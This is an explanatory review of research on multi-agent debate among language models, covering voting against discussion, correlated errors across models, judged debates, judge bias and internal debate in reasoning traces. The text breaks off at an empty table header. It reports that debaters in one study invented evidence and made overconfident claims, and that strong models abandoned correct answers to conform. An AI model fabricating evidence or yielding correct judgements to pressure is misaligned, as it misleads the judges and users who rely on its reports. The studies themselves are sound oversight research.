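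A vote helps most when the copies make different mistakes. A single Qwen copy got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, and voting removed nearly all the errors, so most errors must have been random slips. On the medical questions, a single copy scored 78.7% and the vote 79.4%, presumably because the copies had the same gaps in their knowledge. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that a majority vote can systematically entrench wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated.

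Choi and colleagues found much the same on two benchmarks with a larger Qwen model, and on four with three copies of GPT-4. When the Qwen copies were given professional roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion scored 84% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82%, a difference of five questions. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

The earlier result in favour of discussion may be partly due to the software that extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction method on school mathematics, discussion scored 75% and the vote 67%. When they instead told the copies to write the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 89% and the vote 94%. The old method had marked some correct answers wrong because it failed to find them in the text.

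A vote also needs answers that a program can match and count, so it can't easily combine outputs such as five summaries of a news article. Choi and colleagues tried discussion on 30 such articles, and the summaries' overlap with reference summaries barely changed from round to round.

### Why discussion might change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of discussion in which each copy's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. If there are two possible answers and a copy has a count of 6 for the right one and 4 for the wrong one, written (6, 4), it gives the right answer with probability 6/10. When a copy reads the group's answers, including its own, it adds 1 to the matching count for each answer.

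If five copies all start at (6, 4), an average of three of their five answers will be right. After reading them, a copy's belief in the right answer is on average

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 9/15 = 0.6.

The belief can still change in a particular discussion. It rises to 11/15 (0.73) if all five answers are right and falls to 7/15 (0.47) if only one is right. But averaged over all possible discussions, the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, and a gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

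The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies whose answers it reads. This is always true of identical copies that all read one another, but may not be when copies read only some of the others, because they then see different evidence.

Unlike discussion, voting can improve on a single copy in this model. If five independent answers each have a 0.6 chance of being right, at least three are right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues also prove that a large enough vote is almost certain to be right whenever the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below one half. Voting can also do worse than a single copy. If there are two options and each copy has a 0.4 chance of being right, a vote of five is right 32% of the time.

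The theorem is about what each copy believes, so it doesn't directly show how accurate a vote is after discussion. In the (6, 4) example, a vote after one round of discussion is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a vote on the first answers. Discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate because all the copies have read the same five answers, so an unlucky set misleads all of them. A vote on fifteen independent answers, which take as much computing as a two-round discussion, would be right 79% of the time.

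### Do copies only count answers?

The theorem assumes that a copy counts answers without checking the reasons behind them. In the screening example, suppose four copies repeat Ben's figure of 2% for test A's false alarms and one gives the correct 3%. A copy that only counts answers will move towards 2%, but one that looks at the data sheet will move to 3%, however many others disagree.

Even a slight ability to recognise right answers changes the result. If a copy at (6, 4) reads three right answers and two wrong ones, but gives each right answer one and a half times the weight of a wrong one, its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 10.5/16.5, or 0.64. This should happen most often with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

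Choi and colleagues tested their model by tracking the copies' average accuracy before any vote. It hardly changed from round to round on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts. But their figures start after the first exchange, which seems to have lowered Qwen's accuracy in mathematics by much more than simple counting explains. One copy working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, while the five copies averaged 54% after reading one another's answers. On school mathematics, the figure fell from 87% to 77%.

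Pulici and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition and university mathematics. Before any training for discussion, the model's average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.9% when copies read three earlier answers and tried again. They scored each copy separately, so the gain didn't come from a final vote. It still doesn't prove that the copies checked the reasoning, because a copy can also become more accurate by adopting the most common answer.

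*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that discussion can beat a vote under conditions that include some initial support for the right answer. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how copies use the answers they read.

*When Debate Helps* (2026) adds that someone must be able to verify the right answer once a minority has proposed it. A discussion that only mixes the copies' answers is not guaranteed to improve on a vote.

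The copies could also state how confident they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that average belief in the right answer rises during discussion if copies tend to be more confident when they are right. Starting with more varied answers helps less, because it improves the group's initial chances but doesn't make the discussion improve them further. Training can have a similar effect to stating confidence. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds to the theorem's model a private critique that training pushes towards the right answer.

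In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) doubt that stated confidence is reliable, since language models often report high confidence in faulty reasoning. If some copies do this in a discussion, the others will give extra weight to wrong answers.

### Protecting right answers during the discussion

Choi and colleagues used their theorem to design changes to the discussion. In the first, a copy that gave the right answer kept it from then on. With five rounds and every copy reading all the others, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from 71% to 83%. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer. The 83% is high even for an upper limit, because the method also locks in lucky guesses, and every extra round gives a copy another chance to guess.

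Two practical versions used the majority answer as a stand-in for the correct one. In one, a copy kept its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, each copy had a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer. These raised accuracy in the same setting to 75% and 76%, but a vote without any discussion reached 77%. Both versions had lower average accuracy than the plain vote in every setting tested. The improvements may therefore come mainly from limiting the accuracy lost through discussion.

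Following the majority also fails when the majority is wrong. Wu and colleagues call this problem blind conformity, in which copies in the minority abandon their own reasoning to agree with the rest. *Minority Sentinel* uses both how the discussion went and the final count to decide when to overturn the vote.

Pressure to agree can also make a group worse than its best member. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to find errors in another model's work. The two models often missed different errors, so a pair that always followed whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than its better member alone.

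When Chen and colleagues asked the models to reach a consensus, the result was close to the average of the two. A strong model paired with a weaker one sometimes gave up a correct judgement to reach agreement. Judged debates between opponents did even worse. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model alone.

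Chen and colleagues then told each debater to look for evidence the other had missed and to accept the other's correct points. The debaters also had to support their claims with quotations that a program could check. Of the three formats, only this one beat the stronger model on average.

The paper also gives a theoretical ranking, with collaboration first, consensus second and competition last. This ranking is less convincing than the experiment because it compares the best possible outcomes of collaboration and consensus with the worst possible outcome of competition. The theory also assumes that collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, whereas the experiment only instructed them to.

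### Choosing which answers to pass on

A group can keep its disagreements even if the copies don't defend them. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter between rounds, a separate language model that selects the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority. The filter outputs only the numbers of the copies it has chosen, and a program passes on their original messages, so the filter can't distort an argument by rewriting it. Each copy also sees the latest majority answer and a measure of how uncertain the others were.

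Repeated answers add less information than their number suggests. Under some simplifying assumptions, N answers with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more answers can never raise that figure above 2.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on six of the seven benchmarks that Choi and colleagues had used, with these average results:

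| Model | Plain discussion | Majority vote | Discussion with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Filtered discussion beat the vote with all four models, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Plain discussion beat the vote with two models, although the difference for Llama was negligible.

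These gains are evidence that copies do more than count each other's answers. The filter selects answers that disagree, whether or not they are right. Suppose it shows a copy at (6, 4) one right answer and one wrong one, instead of three right and two wrong. If the copy only counted, its belief in the right answer would fall from 0.60 to 7/12, or about 0.58. For the filter to help, the copy must sometimes recognize that the minority answer is better. However, the added majority answer and uncertainty scores may explain part of the improvement.

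Discussion with the filter also uses more compute than a vote among the same number of copies. Its lead might shrink if the vote used equal compute to collect more answers.

Wu and colleagues go further and train a small program to choose which answers each copy reads after each round, based on how similar the copies' conclusions and reasoning are. A second program adjusts how much randomness each copy uses in its next answer. Both programs learn from whether the group's final answer was correct, while the language models stay unchanged. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods with less text to process. Unlike the filter, their method needs questions with known answers for training.

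### Training copies to correct one another

Pulici and colleagues trained the language model itself, with three copies to produce answers and three critics to improve on them. Apart from a small bonus for short correct answers, a critic's training signal was

2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0, minus the share of the first three answers that were right).

If only one of the three first answers is right, a critic that answers correctly gets 2 × (1 − 1/3), or about 1.33. If all three are right, a correct critic gets 0 and a wrong one gets −2. A critic therefore scores highest when it is right and the others are wrong.

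After training, the critics' average accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for untrained copies in the same roles. A third round raised it to 43.3%. The special training signal may not explain the improvement, since critics trained with an ordinary signal reached 41.1%, and the difference could be due to chance.

The trained group produces nearly 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared it with a vote using the same amount of computing, so they can't yet show that the trained discussion justifies the computing it uses.

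## Debate between different models

The case for having a model debate a different model instead of its own copy rests on three premises:

- Copies of one model miss the same errors.
- Separately trained models miss different errors.
- If one debater sees an error, the judge will hear about it and recognise it as an error.

In the screening example, Ada treats the share of cases a test finds as the chance that a positive result is correct. If Ben is a copy of Ada and the model often confuses the two, he will probably accept her argument. A model from another developer may have learned the difference and would then object.

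Suppose that each debater, working alone, would miss 20 out of 100 flaws. If they always miss the same ones, 20 flaws escape both. If their errors are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% do. Real models fall somewhere in between. A correlation ρ describes where, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The share of flaws that both debaters miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If the two debaters' misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 13.6% of the flaws. Out of 100 flaws, the first debater misses 20, and its opponent catches only about 6 of those, compared with 16 if their misses were independent.

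### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Shared wrong answers are worse for a debate than different wrong answers, because the debaters don't disagree.

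Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by over 5 points when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. Models from different companies can also be related. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

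*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. The study first subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. After this adjustment, more capable models still made more similar mistakes.

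Measurements from 2026 suggest that models from different companies still tend to get the same questions wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two chatbot replies was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on that dataset and 0.60 on a second. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 current models on a mixture of mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities, and also compared repeated answers from the same model.

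The last column of this table applies each correlation to the example in which each debater misses 20% of flaws:

| Source | Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Flaws both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | The same small model twice | 0.91 | 18.5% |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Two different small models | 0.59 | 13.5% |
| Chen | Two models from one family | 0.53 | 12.4% |
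| Chen | Two models from different families | 0.46 | 11.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, in pairs | 0.56–0.60 | 13.0–13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | A frontier model and a small open model | 0.07 | 5.1% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because none of these studies measured how often models miss flaws in an argument, and the correlations in the first two rows are for the size of numerical errors, not for right and wrong answers. The first premise still looks sound, since two answers from the same model have almost identical errors. The second is only partly true. Replacing the copy with a different model reduces the missed flaws from 18.5% to 13.5%, while independent errors would reduce them to 4%. In Chen's data, choosing an opponent from another model family rather than the same family gains only about one more point.

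The overlap also depends on the subject. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. Large groups of models can also fail on the same problems. When Josef Chen gave 67 models a set of competition mathematics problems, they all failed on the same 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. That figure rests on only 17 problems.

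A developer could look for less similar opponents by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the texts of two models together, much as a zip program does. The more patterns the texts share, the smaller the compressed file. The method needs no answer key. Across 38 models, the pairs with the least similar texts had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167), while comparing the meaning of the texts barely predicted shared failure. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

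### Mixed groups at equal cost

Even when one model in a group has the right answer, the group may not adopt it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and on 98.4% of the questions at least one of them was right. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right. A discussion should do better than a vote if the models with the right answer can explain it convincingly.

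Early evidence for mixed groups was encouraging. ReConcile, a 2023 system, held round-table discussions among different models, and later papers often cite it as a success for mixing. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported another success with a method that randomly sent each turn of a discussion to either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. *PACE* (2026) re-examined their results. In three of four discussion systems, the mixture beat the better of the two models used alone in the same system. However, Zhang and colleagues hadn't compared the mixture with a vote that used the same amount of computing.

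The results in *M3MAD-Bench* are less favourable. Groups of three different small models mostly scored between the worst and the best group of identical models. Choi and colleagues also call some of their groups heterogeneous, but these were the Qwen copies in professional roles, not separately trained models.

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a fairer comparison with small open models. They formed 80 teams of three different models. Each team discussed a question for three rounds, writing nine answers in total. The baseline was a vote among nine independent answers, three from each of the same models. The tasks were arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

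Discussion scored 88.4% on average and the vote 89.4%. The difference was about the same on a second set of problems. Groups of five drawn from four models did about as well in discussion as in a vote. Counting answers also understates the computation discussion uses, because the models have to read one another's text. In a similar comparison with groups of identical models, discussion processed 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote.

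The discussions did correct mistakes. When most of a group was wrong in the first round, mixed groups overturned the majority 64% of the time, and uniform groups did so 43% of the time. This supports the idea that a different model can expose an error to the others. But collecting more independent answers from the same models, without discussion, corrected at least as many mistakes.

The members' strength mattered more than their diversity. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, and teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6%. Some weaker teams beat their best member by at least 10 points on a task. In those cases, voting improved on that member's score by an average of 16.4 points, and discussion improved on it by 13.5. Mixing models and skipping the discussion therefore seems better for questions with short answers that a program can count. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether larger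 models would benefit more from discussion.

They also found a technical fault that may have made discussion look worse in other studies. A discussion grows with every round, and some models ran out of room and returned blank answers, which the software marked as wrong. Among groups of identical models, discussion scored 1.8 points below the vote before this was fixed and tied with it afterward.

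Mixing different models can make a vote more accurate even when some of them are weak. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models, which were right only about two thirds of the time, to six frontier models. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the other. But on the first dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the other eight.

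### When one debater is stronger

A weak debater could also help in a judged debate. Suppose the small open model misses 40% of flaws instead of 20%. If the correlation between its misses and a frontier model's is 0.07, both would miss the same 9% or so of flaws, still fewer than two frontier models would both miss. But the small model would also raise more mistaken objections, and it would have to persuade the judge when it was right.

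*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) introduces a benchmark that ranks models by their debates over 50 difficult exam questions, with the multiple-choice options removed. One model receives the official answer and defends it. The other is told that this answer is wrong and has to propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, sees the question and the debate but is not given the official answer. After at least two rounds, it picks a winner or asks for another round. If it is still undecided after five, the defender of the official answer wins.

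Each of eleven models debated every other model on every question, once in each role, for a total of 5,500 debates. Stronger models typically won 70% to 90% of their debates against weaker ones. When Mistral 7B, a small model, defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won only 10% of the debates, and the judge sided with the wrong answer in the other 90%.

Swapping sides separates the strength of the debaters from the strength of their answers. The results for DeepSeek V3 against Llama 3.1 8B show how:

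| Who defends the official answer | DeepSeek V3 wins | Llama 3.1 8B wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 88% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 22% |

DeepSeek won 83% of all these debates. The official answer won 88% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 22% when Llama did, an average of 55%. The result of a debate was therefore a good indicator of which model was stronger, but little better than chance at indicating which answer was right.

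A judge can also swap the sides on a single question. In the screening example, Ada would argue for test B and then, in a fresh debate, for test A. If Ada wins both times, the judge learns that she is the better debater but learns nothing about the tests. If the debater arguing for test A wins both times, that is some evidence for test A.

With the DeepSeek and Llama figures, this would rarely settle the question. If the two debates on each question were independent, the correct answer would win both about 19% of the time (0.22 × 0.88), and the wrong answer about 9%. In the remaining 71% or so, the same debater would win both times, whichever answer it defended. The judge would get a clear result on only about 29% of questions, and about a third of those results would be wrong. Swapping sides removes the stronger debater's advantage from the average, but it doesn't add the good arguments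 the weaker debater failed to make.

### Ratings from repeated debates

A benchmark for ranking models should measure the stronger debater's advantage. The simplest score is the number of wins, but this is fair only if every model has faced the same opponents. Rating systems from chess and video games can rank models that have faced different opponents.

In the Elo system, used in chess, the winner takes points from the loser and takes more for an unexpected win. DeepSeek's 83% against Llama corresponds to a lead of about 275 points. Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the results at once. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for video games, estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is.

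Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill because adding a new model changed the existing scores least. DeepSeek V3's TrueSkill score fell from 492.0 to 489.4, while its Bradley–Terry score rose from 1963 to 1981. The two systems use different scales, so these changes are hard to compare directly.

The final ranking was close to the ranking by exam accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best exam score, 80% against DeepSeek V3's 74%, but DeepSeek won 759 of its 1,000 debates and Claude won 718. Cao and Zhao also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the exam questions. Its exam score rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original. With about 100 debates, the two versions could easily be equally good at debating, so the safe conclusion is that memorising the answers didn't help it argue.

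Ratings could also help developers find evenly matched opponents for a debate meant to reach the truth. Two frontier models are close in strength, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Pairing a frontier model with a small open model would reduce this overlap, but the small model may lose even when it is right.

### Judges that share a debater's mistakes

When different models debate, one may be more closely related to the judge. Earlier research had found that models rate their own answers too highly, and Goel and colleagues tested whether they also favour models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked other models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the exam (51% against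 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, even if it doesn't recognise the style of a related model. A judge that confuses the share of cases a test detects with the chance that a positive result is correct will find Ada convincing, whichever company trained her. Choosing a judge from a third company therefore helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the debaters.

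Both studies used single answers, with no opponent to object. Cao and Zhao come closer to testing the problem in debates, although they designed their experiment to check the ranking. They repeated a small tournament with seven judges. Among the debaters were GPT-4o mini and three models from the French company Mistral, which between them fought 600 debates under each judge. GPT-4o mini took part in 300, always against a Mistral model:

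| Judge | Developer of the judge | Debates won by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 191 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 192 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral | 190 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 176 |

Only Mistral Large's verdicts look at all like favouritism, and a difference of about 15 wins could be due to chance. Six of the seven judges ranked the four debaters in the same order. The exception, Mistral 7B, often failed to give its verdict in the required form, so the software awarded those debates to the defender by default. The experiment would probably have revealed a strong family bias, but it is too small to rule out a modest one, and all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

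If a judge favours one debater, swapping sides gives each answer the same benefit. It doesn't correct the debaters' ratings, because the favoured debater gains whichever side it argues. Comparing the verdicts of judges from several developers is a safer way to rank debaters.

### Training different models against each other

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to debate each other. *Learning from Self-Debate* partly addresses this by training models on debates with themselves and then putting different models in one group. A group of three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B models trained this way gained 5 points on average from discussion. This suggests the skills carry over to unfamiliar partners, but the models were cooperating and both came from the same developer.

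*Dr. MAS* (2026) trains different models together in cooperating roles. Qwen2.5-7B checked the work while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B searched for information and wrote answers. The team performed almost as well as an all-Qwen2.5-7B team, at 42% lower cost. So different models can be trained together, but these models shared a goal, whereas opponents in a judged debate gain only at each other's expense.

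The effects of training different models against each other are hard to predict. Copies of one model improve together, but one of two different models could become stronger than the other. If the weaker model lost every debate, it would receive the same reward whatever it said and would stop learning. The stronger model could win with poor arguments, so training would do little to improve them. Changing opponents often and using ratings to match models of similar strength might prevent this. Irving and colleagues' idea of letting each debater read the other's activations would also be harder to apply, because activations don't have the same meaning in different models.

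A cheaper experiment could test the basic case for different models before anyone trains them. The same debater would face a copy of itself and then an equally strong model from another developer, on the same questions and before the same weaker judge. If the three premises hold, the judge should be more accurate when the opponent is the other developer's model. Neither the vote comparisons of Ferreira and colleagues nor the rankings of Cao and Zhao measure this difference in accuracy.

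## Debate inside one model's reasoning

One model can also write both sides of an argument. This takes less compute than running two debaters, and a reasoning model already produces a long trace that could contain the argument. But "internal debate" can mean four different things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

### Four kinds of internal debate

The simplest form is self-criticism, where a prompt tells the model to answer a question and then argue against its own answer. In the screening example, Ada would recommend test B and then have to write the best case for test A.

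In a scripted dialogue, as in *DialogueReason*, one model writes all the roles in a single text. Ada and Ben would both be characters in that text.

Debate is spontaneous when a model produces it in a reasoning trace without being asked, as in DeepSeek-R1's objection to its own chemistry reasoning. Ada's trace might include "Wait, that's only the share of sick people who test positive."

In self-debate training, developers show a model two of its own answers to a question, often conflicting ones, and reward it for answering correctly after reading both. Once trained, the model may answer questions without any debate.

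### Looking for arguments in reasoning traces

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, by Kim and colleagues, looks for spontaneous debate in models' reasoning. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary ones. The most useful comparisons are with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which share their base models with R1 and QwQ respectively.

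Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the traces and counted four conversational behaviours. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning models' traces contained each behaviour at least twice, after adjusting for the problem and trace length. The last column gives the agreement between Gemini's counts and a human rater's, where 1 is perfect.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen2.5-32B | Agreement with human |
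|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 | 0.63 |
| Shifting to another idea or approach | +21.3 | +37.8 | 0.74 |
| Conflict, such as "Wait, that can't be right" | No significant increase reported | +29.3 | 0.86 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 | 0.66 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to debate, so the lack of an increase for DeepSeek-R1 weakens the case a little. But Gemini separately counted expressions of disagreement, antagonism and tension, and these were 16 points more common in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in DeepSeek-V3's.

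Most of these behaviours occurred more often on harder problems. This fits the idea that arguing helps, but there is also more reason to check the work when a problem is hard.

Gemini then estimated how many perspectives each trace contained and assigned each one a personality and a field of expertise. It found five in the chemistry trace, including a sceptical checker, and seven in a trace about rewriting a single sentence. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, an independent commentary, estimates from the charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and other models averaged 1.4.

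To test these counts, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely. Gemini matched 82% of the text to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four.

However, each of those debates had at least two speakers, so the test shows only that Gemini can separate voices that really are different. A reasoning trace may be the work of a single writer who keeps changing their mind, and the test didn't include that case. According to the commentary, the personality scores are also less well tested than the other measures.

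### Steering a model towards surprise

Counting these behaviours can't show whether they improve the answers, so Kim and colleagues tried to increase them directly in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 32,768 features, they chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" when a speaker expresses surprise or realisation. About two thirds of the passages that activated it were conversations. They added or subtracted this feature in the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering.

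The test consisted of 1,024 arithmetic puzzles in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, one way to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

| Steering | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Surprise feature subtracted | 23.8% |
| No steering | 27.1% |
| Surprise feature added | 54.8% |

Adding the feature also made all four conversational behaviours more frequent, and subtracting it made them rarer. Steering more strongly in either direction lowered accuracy.

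Any disturbance to the activations might have had some effect, so the team repeated the test with 300 randomly chosen features that were relatively common in conversation and 300 that weren't. The conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 points more than the others. This suggests that conversation in general helps a little, but the difference is far smaller than the 28-point gain from the surprise feature, which the researchers had picked by hand.

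Subtracting the feature lowered the score by only about 3 points, even though it reduced conflict and checking. If internal debate normally accounted for much of the model's success, suppressing it should have lowered the score more.

### Is it debate or just checking?

Persistence helps with these puzzles because a solver can try a combination, see that it misses the target and try another. "Oh!" and "Wait" are natural things to write after noticing a mistake, so the surprise feature may simply make the model check its work and start again.

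Some of the measurements support this. With the feature added, the average trace contained 5.8 more checks of a result against the target and 0.9 more abandoned approaches. Conflicts between perspectives increased by 1.1, but only this figure is adjusted for the length of the trace.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from four problem-solving habits: checking, backtracking, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. In their statistical model, steering raised accuracy by 29 points, and the four habits accounted for 6.6 of those points, a little over a fifth. They interpret the rest as a direct effect, in which conversational features help the model explore possible solutions.

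The unexplained part could include anything else that steering changed, such as how many combinations the model tried before giving up. Mistakes in Gemini's counts would also tend to make the habits look less important than they were. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that some unknown internal process could produce both the conversation and the better reasoning, without one causing the other.

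The screening example shows where debate could do more than checking. Ben can correct his figure by rereading the data sheet, but Ada draws the wrong conclusion from correct figures, so someone has to question her reasoning. The arithmetic puzzles test only mistakes that a calculation can reveal, so they provide little evidence on whether internal debate would help her.

### Teaching small models with dialogues

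In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on the same kind of puzzle. The model received a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for using the required format, but no reward for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%.

Questions and conflict became more common as the model improved, but reconciliation hardly increased. By step 120, the model was using "we" and writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". So a reward for correct answers alone can produce conversational writing. Checking and backtracking increased at the same time, so we can't separate their effects from those of conversational writing in this run.

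The team then tested whether the form of an example matters. A larger Qwen model wrote solutions to 600 puzzles in two versions, a dialogue between two to four characters and a monologue. In one dialogue, an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer take turns until they agree on an answer. All the examples ended with the right answer. Each small model first learned to imitate one version, then trained on puzzles with the same reward as before.

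| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* describes this as perhaps the study's strongest evidence, because the two versions differ only in format. It also notes that Qwen reached only 6% at step 40 without examples, so the monologues provided most of its head start. The two Qwen versions eventually reached almost the same accuracy, while the gap between the Llama versions remained.

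The dialogues and monologues may differ in more than format, however. In Kim and colleagues' sample dialogue, the characters reach 20 instead of 32 and have to recalculate, while the matching monologue goes straight to the solution. The models may have learned from the dialogues to recover from mistakes, which a model could also do in a monologue. A fairer comparison would use monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections.

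Dialogue training also helped Qwen learn a different task, recognising false political headlines. But the comparison there was with a model that had seen no examples, so training on monologues might have helped just as much.

These experiments support the claim that reasoning training makes a model's text more like a conversation. They are much weaker evidence that the model reasons from several distinct points of view. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion in a simulated group or one simulated mind imagining such a discussion.

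### Training a model on its own disagreements

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains models to deal with conflicting answers. Its method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem. Each earns a reward of +1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
2. A program selects two of the answers. In the version that generally worked best, one has the most common final answer and the other has the second most common, in random order.
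3. The model reads both and writes four or eight new answers, with the same reward.
4. Training makes the more successful answers in both rounds more likely.

Training compares each answer with other attempts in the same round. If two of the eight first answers are right, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. A right answer gets a training signal of (1 + 0.5) / 0.87, or about +1.7, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the method skips the problem.

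The two selected answers may both be wrong, in which case the model has to reject both. Training rewards the model for judging arguments well and gives no reward for persuasion, unlike self-play debate, which rewards winning arguments.

The theory behind the method builds on Choi and colleagues' model of discussion. In their example, a copy with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one keeps an average belief of 0.6 after reading five answers. Now suppose that the copy also examines the reasoning and adds five counts of its own, four of them to the right answer. Its average belief rises to

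(6 + 3 + 4) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 13/20 = 0.65.

If the copy had divided those five counts 3 to 2, in line with its existing belief, it would have stayed at 0.6. Training is meant to teach the copy to favour the right answer when it divides the counts. The benefit shrinks with each round because the copy already holds more counts, so an equally good critique in the next round would add about 0.03 instead of 0.05.

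The main experiment compared this training with ordinary training that left out the debate step. The results are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems, with the ordinary training first in each cell:

| Model | Answering alone | Vote among five copies | Discussion among five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
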